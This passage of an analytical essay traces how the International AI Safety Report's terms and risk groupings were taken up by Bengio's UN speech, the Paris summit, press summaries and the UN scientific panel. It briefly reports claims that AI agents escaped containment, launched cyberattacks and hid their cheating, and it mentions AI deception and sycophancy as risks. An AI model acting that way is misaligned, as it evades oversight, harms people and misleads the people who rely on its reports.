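The speech uses none of the report's three word choices. It never uses the term "general-purpose AI". It lists three threats, just as the report has three groups of risks, but only misuse closely matches one of those groups, and Bengio limits it to catastrophic misuse. Loss of control has its own heading, as in the 2023 British discussion paper, and bias and job losses do not appear. Bengio keeps a little of the report's caution in one clause, granting that "the future remains uncertain and debated".

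The evidence had changed by September 2026, when Bengio told the Council that AI agents had recently escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. His speech also had only one author, and the report's ban on policy recommendations did not apply to it. It would therefore be unfair to conclude from the contrast between the speech and the report that he had hidden his views in the report. If anything, the contrast is mild evidence that the report's process worked, since a Chair who had signed the extinction statement in 2023 put his name to a much more reserved text in 2025.

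The speech is also blunter than the report about companies. The 2025 key findings attribute the choices that determine AI's future to "societies and governments". Bengio told the Security Council that the race to build more powerful systems resulted from choices "made by the companies themselves". He wanted companies to be accountable and called concentrated power a global threat. Present-harm researchers had been asking for this since 2023, so they might prefer the speech's account of who is responsible but the report's choice of risks.

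### A back room in Paris

Governments received the 2025 report at the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, less than two weeks after its publication. France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened its focus to innovation and investment. RUSI, a London defence and security think tank, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers "relegated" discussion of the report to a back room. In hotels around the city, other groups presented work on security threats and company safety frameworks.

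RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* adds that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Bengio and his colleagues had called loss of control hypothetical and avoided the word "extinction" in their summary, but this caution seems not to have influenced the summit's organisers. The same article calls the report a summary of "the scientific consensus" on AI's risks. This description is favourable but inaccurate, because the report records no consensus on several of the largest risks.

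The summit's final statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, aims to advance the public interest and bridge digital divides. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* counts 58 countries among the signatories and notes that the statement has nothing concrete on AI risks and "doesn't even mention" the International AI Safety Report. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* also found no substantial commitments to safety. Britain, which had commissioned the report, refused to sign the statement, as did the United States, so a country's opinion of the report can't be inferred from whether it signed in Paris.

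Andrea Miotti of ControlAI criticized the summit over catastrophic risk. In Transformer's *Leaked*, which printed a draft of the governments' statement, he complained that it contained "absolutely nothing" about the security risks of superintelligent AI. His complaint was about that statement, not Bengio's report, which has a whole section on loss of control.

An attendee's account published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, comes closer to criticizing the report. It calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules", which is a little unfair because the report proposes no rules. The account also recalls that a former Chinese ambassador to Britain suggested "TL:DR", internet slang for "too long; didn't read", for the report, which runs to nearly 300 pages.

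None of these accounts describes a government objecting to a particular word. France and its partners wanted to discuss other topics, and the choice between "frontier" and "general-purpose" would not have changed that. The trend continued at the G7 summit in Canada that June. Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* that the leaders' statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety".

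### Did the United States reject the 2026 edition?

Bengio (2025) counted 30 countries on the Expert Advisory Panel in the *Second Key Update* of November 2025. Three months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) counted 29 when they announced the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The missing country is almost certainly the United States, whose nominee was no longer listed.

Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) prints the journalist's paraphrase of this as Bengio's own words. It also attributes to him the journalist's judgement that the refusal was "largely symbolic". Bengio actually said that "the greater the consensus around the world, the better".

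It is misleading to say that the United States didn't "sign" the report, because the rules don't provide for a signing ceremony. The United States probably just declined to be named as a backer, which doesn't necessarily mean it objected to anything in the report. Americans such as Narayanan, Kapoor and Alondra Nelson still contributed.

The reason for the US refusal is unknown, and the US Commerce Department did not respond to a request for comment. American officials may have disliked the content, but the United States had also left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January, so the refusal may have been part of a general retreat from international bodies. *Disappointed But Not Surprised* says the administration obviously wants no constraints on AI. That may well describe American policy, but it doesn't explain the refusal well, because the report imposes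 no constraints on anyone.

### What the summaries put first

The Guardian's headline in January 2025 mentioned jobs, climate and cyberwar. GRIP, a news site for compliance staff, published *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, which goes through the report's three groups of risks in order, starting with fake content. The article also quotes the contributors' admission that they "continue to disagree".

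Wikipedia's article on the report uses a different order. It starts with "concrete harms": privacy violations, scams, unreliable AI and sexual deepfakes, which particularly expose women and children to abuse. It then lists cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control. This order roughly matches the distinction between established and emerging harms in the 2025 key findings, so whoever wrote the summary apparently found that distinction more useful than the three groups.

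Catastrophic-risk researchers have some reason to be disappointed by these summaries, because loss of control comes late or not at all. But Wikipedia's list of concrete harms and the Australian government's examples also omit bias, which Bengio and his colleagues had listed among the established harms. Two short summaries are a small sample. Still, a discriminatory chatbot may be harder to explain in half a sentence than a scam, and a hurried writer may not think of discrimination under the heading "malfunctions".

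The report's vocabulary lasted better. Covering the 2026 edition, IISD, a sustainable development institute, repeated all three groups of risks and listed the risks in each. The law-firm blog Inside Privacy kept the report's term "general-purpose AI" but shortened it to "GPAI", the usual abbreviation in discussions of the EU's AI Act. Lawyers who learn the term this way may assume that the report and the Act define it the same way, but the two definitions differ.

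### What the UN panel kept

The UN's scientific panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). This is the best test of whether the Safety Report's wording has spread, but it is not independent of the Safety Report. Bengio co-chairs the panel, another member, Hoda Heidari, co-wrote the 2025 Safety Report, and the preliminary report repeatedly cites the Safety Report's second edition.

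The panel kept the term "general-purpose AI", defined it in nearly the same way, and calls such systems its main topic. But it uses "frontier" freely for the most advanced models, and it also covers narrow AI, which it calls "task-specific". It reports that task-specific systems are easier to govern where the stakes are high, and it wants guardrails against people accidentally using general-purpose AI for clinical purposes. Dobbe had argued much the same about the Safety Report's subject.

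It did not keep the three groups. The panel arranged its findings in seven domains, listed on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. In simpler words, they are:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in research, medicine, schools and farming
- effects on the economy
- security and the environment
- human rights, democracy and the information people rely on
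- culture, personal autonomy and the safety of children
- how to govern AI and make it reliable

The UN had asked for opportunities as well as risks, so categories covering only harms would not have worked. Sorting by subject also gives human rights their own heading, which the Safety Report never did. The panel's report describes discrimination as a violation of a right and as "illegal in most jurisdictions". Researchers who study present harms will probably prefer that description to the Safety Report's, which classes discrimination as a malfunction.

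However, the panel still groups bias with loss of control, one of the Safety Report's odder pairings, though under a different name. Its security domain lists both as "alignment risks", along with deception by AI and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them regardless of the truth). The panel also gives "systemic risk" yet another meaning, applying the phrase to sycophancy and to what may go wrong when many AI agents interact.

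The panel's executive summary borrows the Safety Report's best-known phrase, saying that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because by the time the evidence exists it might be too late to act. The Safety Report had also warned that acting too early could lead to ineffective or harmful measures. The panel's summary leaves out that warning, so it leans towards acting soon. The web page calls the problem an "evidence challenge", which removes the idea of a choice between two bad options.

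The panel is sometimes more exact than the Safety Report about how far experts differ. It reports that cautious estimates of AI's contribution to productivity are below 1% over ten years, while intermediate ones put economic output 5% to 7% higher over the same period, rather than simply saying that economists disagree. It also lists subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and the extent of the risk from engineered pandemics. But it states, without a qualifier such as "some experts think", that the risk of losing control grows significantly as AI systems become more autonomous. Its executive summary warns of "catastrophic outcomes", while the summary of the 2025 Safety Report does not use the word "catastrophic".

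Like the Safety Report, the panel makes no formal policy recommendations. Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, says this keeps the panel's work from becoming politicised. The disclaimer in the panel's text claims a "broad consensus" and says that no member has to endorse every point.

At the launch, Bengio went further than the disclaimer might suggest. In Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), he says that science cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause "catastrophic harm". His co-chair, Maria Ressa, warned instead that the forces behind AI's advance are "not the forces that will deliver its benefits". The co-chairs thus raised concerns close to those of the two camps while presenting the same document.

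Journalists also chose what to emphasize. *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026) led with the missing guarantee, while *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* (Moon, 2026) led with the slowness of governments. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, emphasized the unequal distribution of benefits, saying in a UN press release that the panel had put this "into a shared scientific language for the first time". That somewhat overstates the panel's novelty, since the 2025 Safety Report had already devoted a section to the global research divide.

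The new headings did not satisfy the Manushya Foundation (2026), an Asian human rights organisation, which wrote on 10 July that calling the panel's report a disappointment was "an understatement". It accepted that the panel had gathered "damning evidence" of accumulated capital in the AI market, but objected that the panel had then retreated into "technocratic, market-friendly remedies" and left the existing structure of power intact. The report had a whole domain on human rights, but the foundation wanted a harsher conclusion, and the panel's mandate was to stay out of politics.
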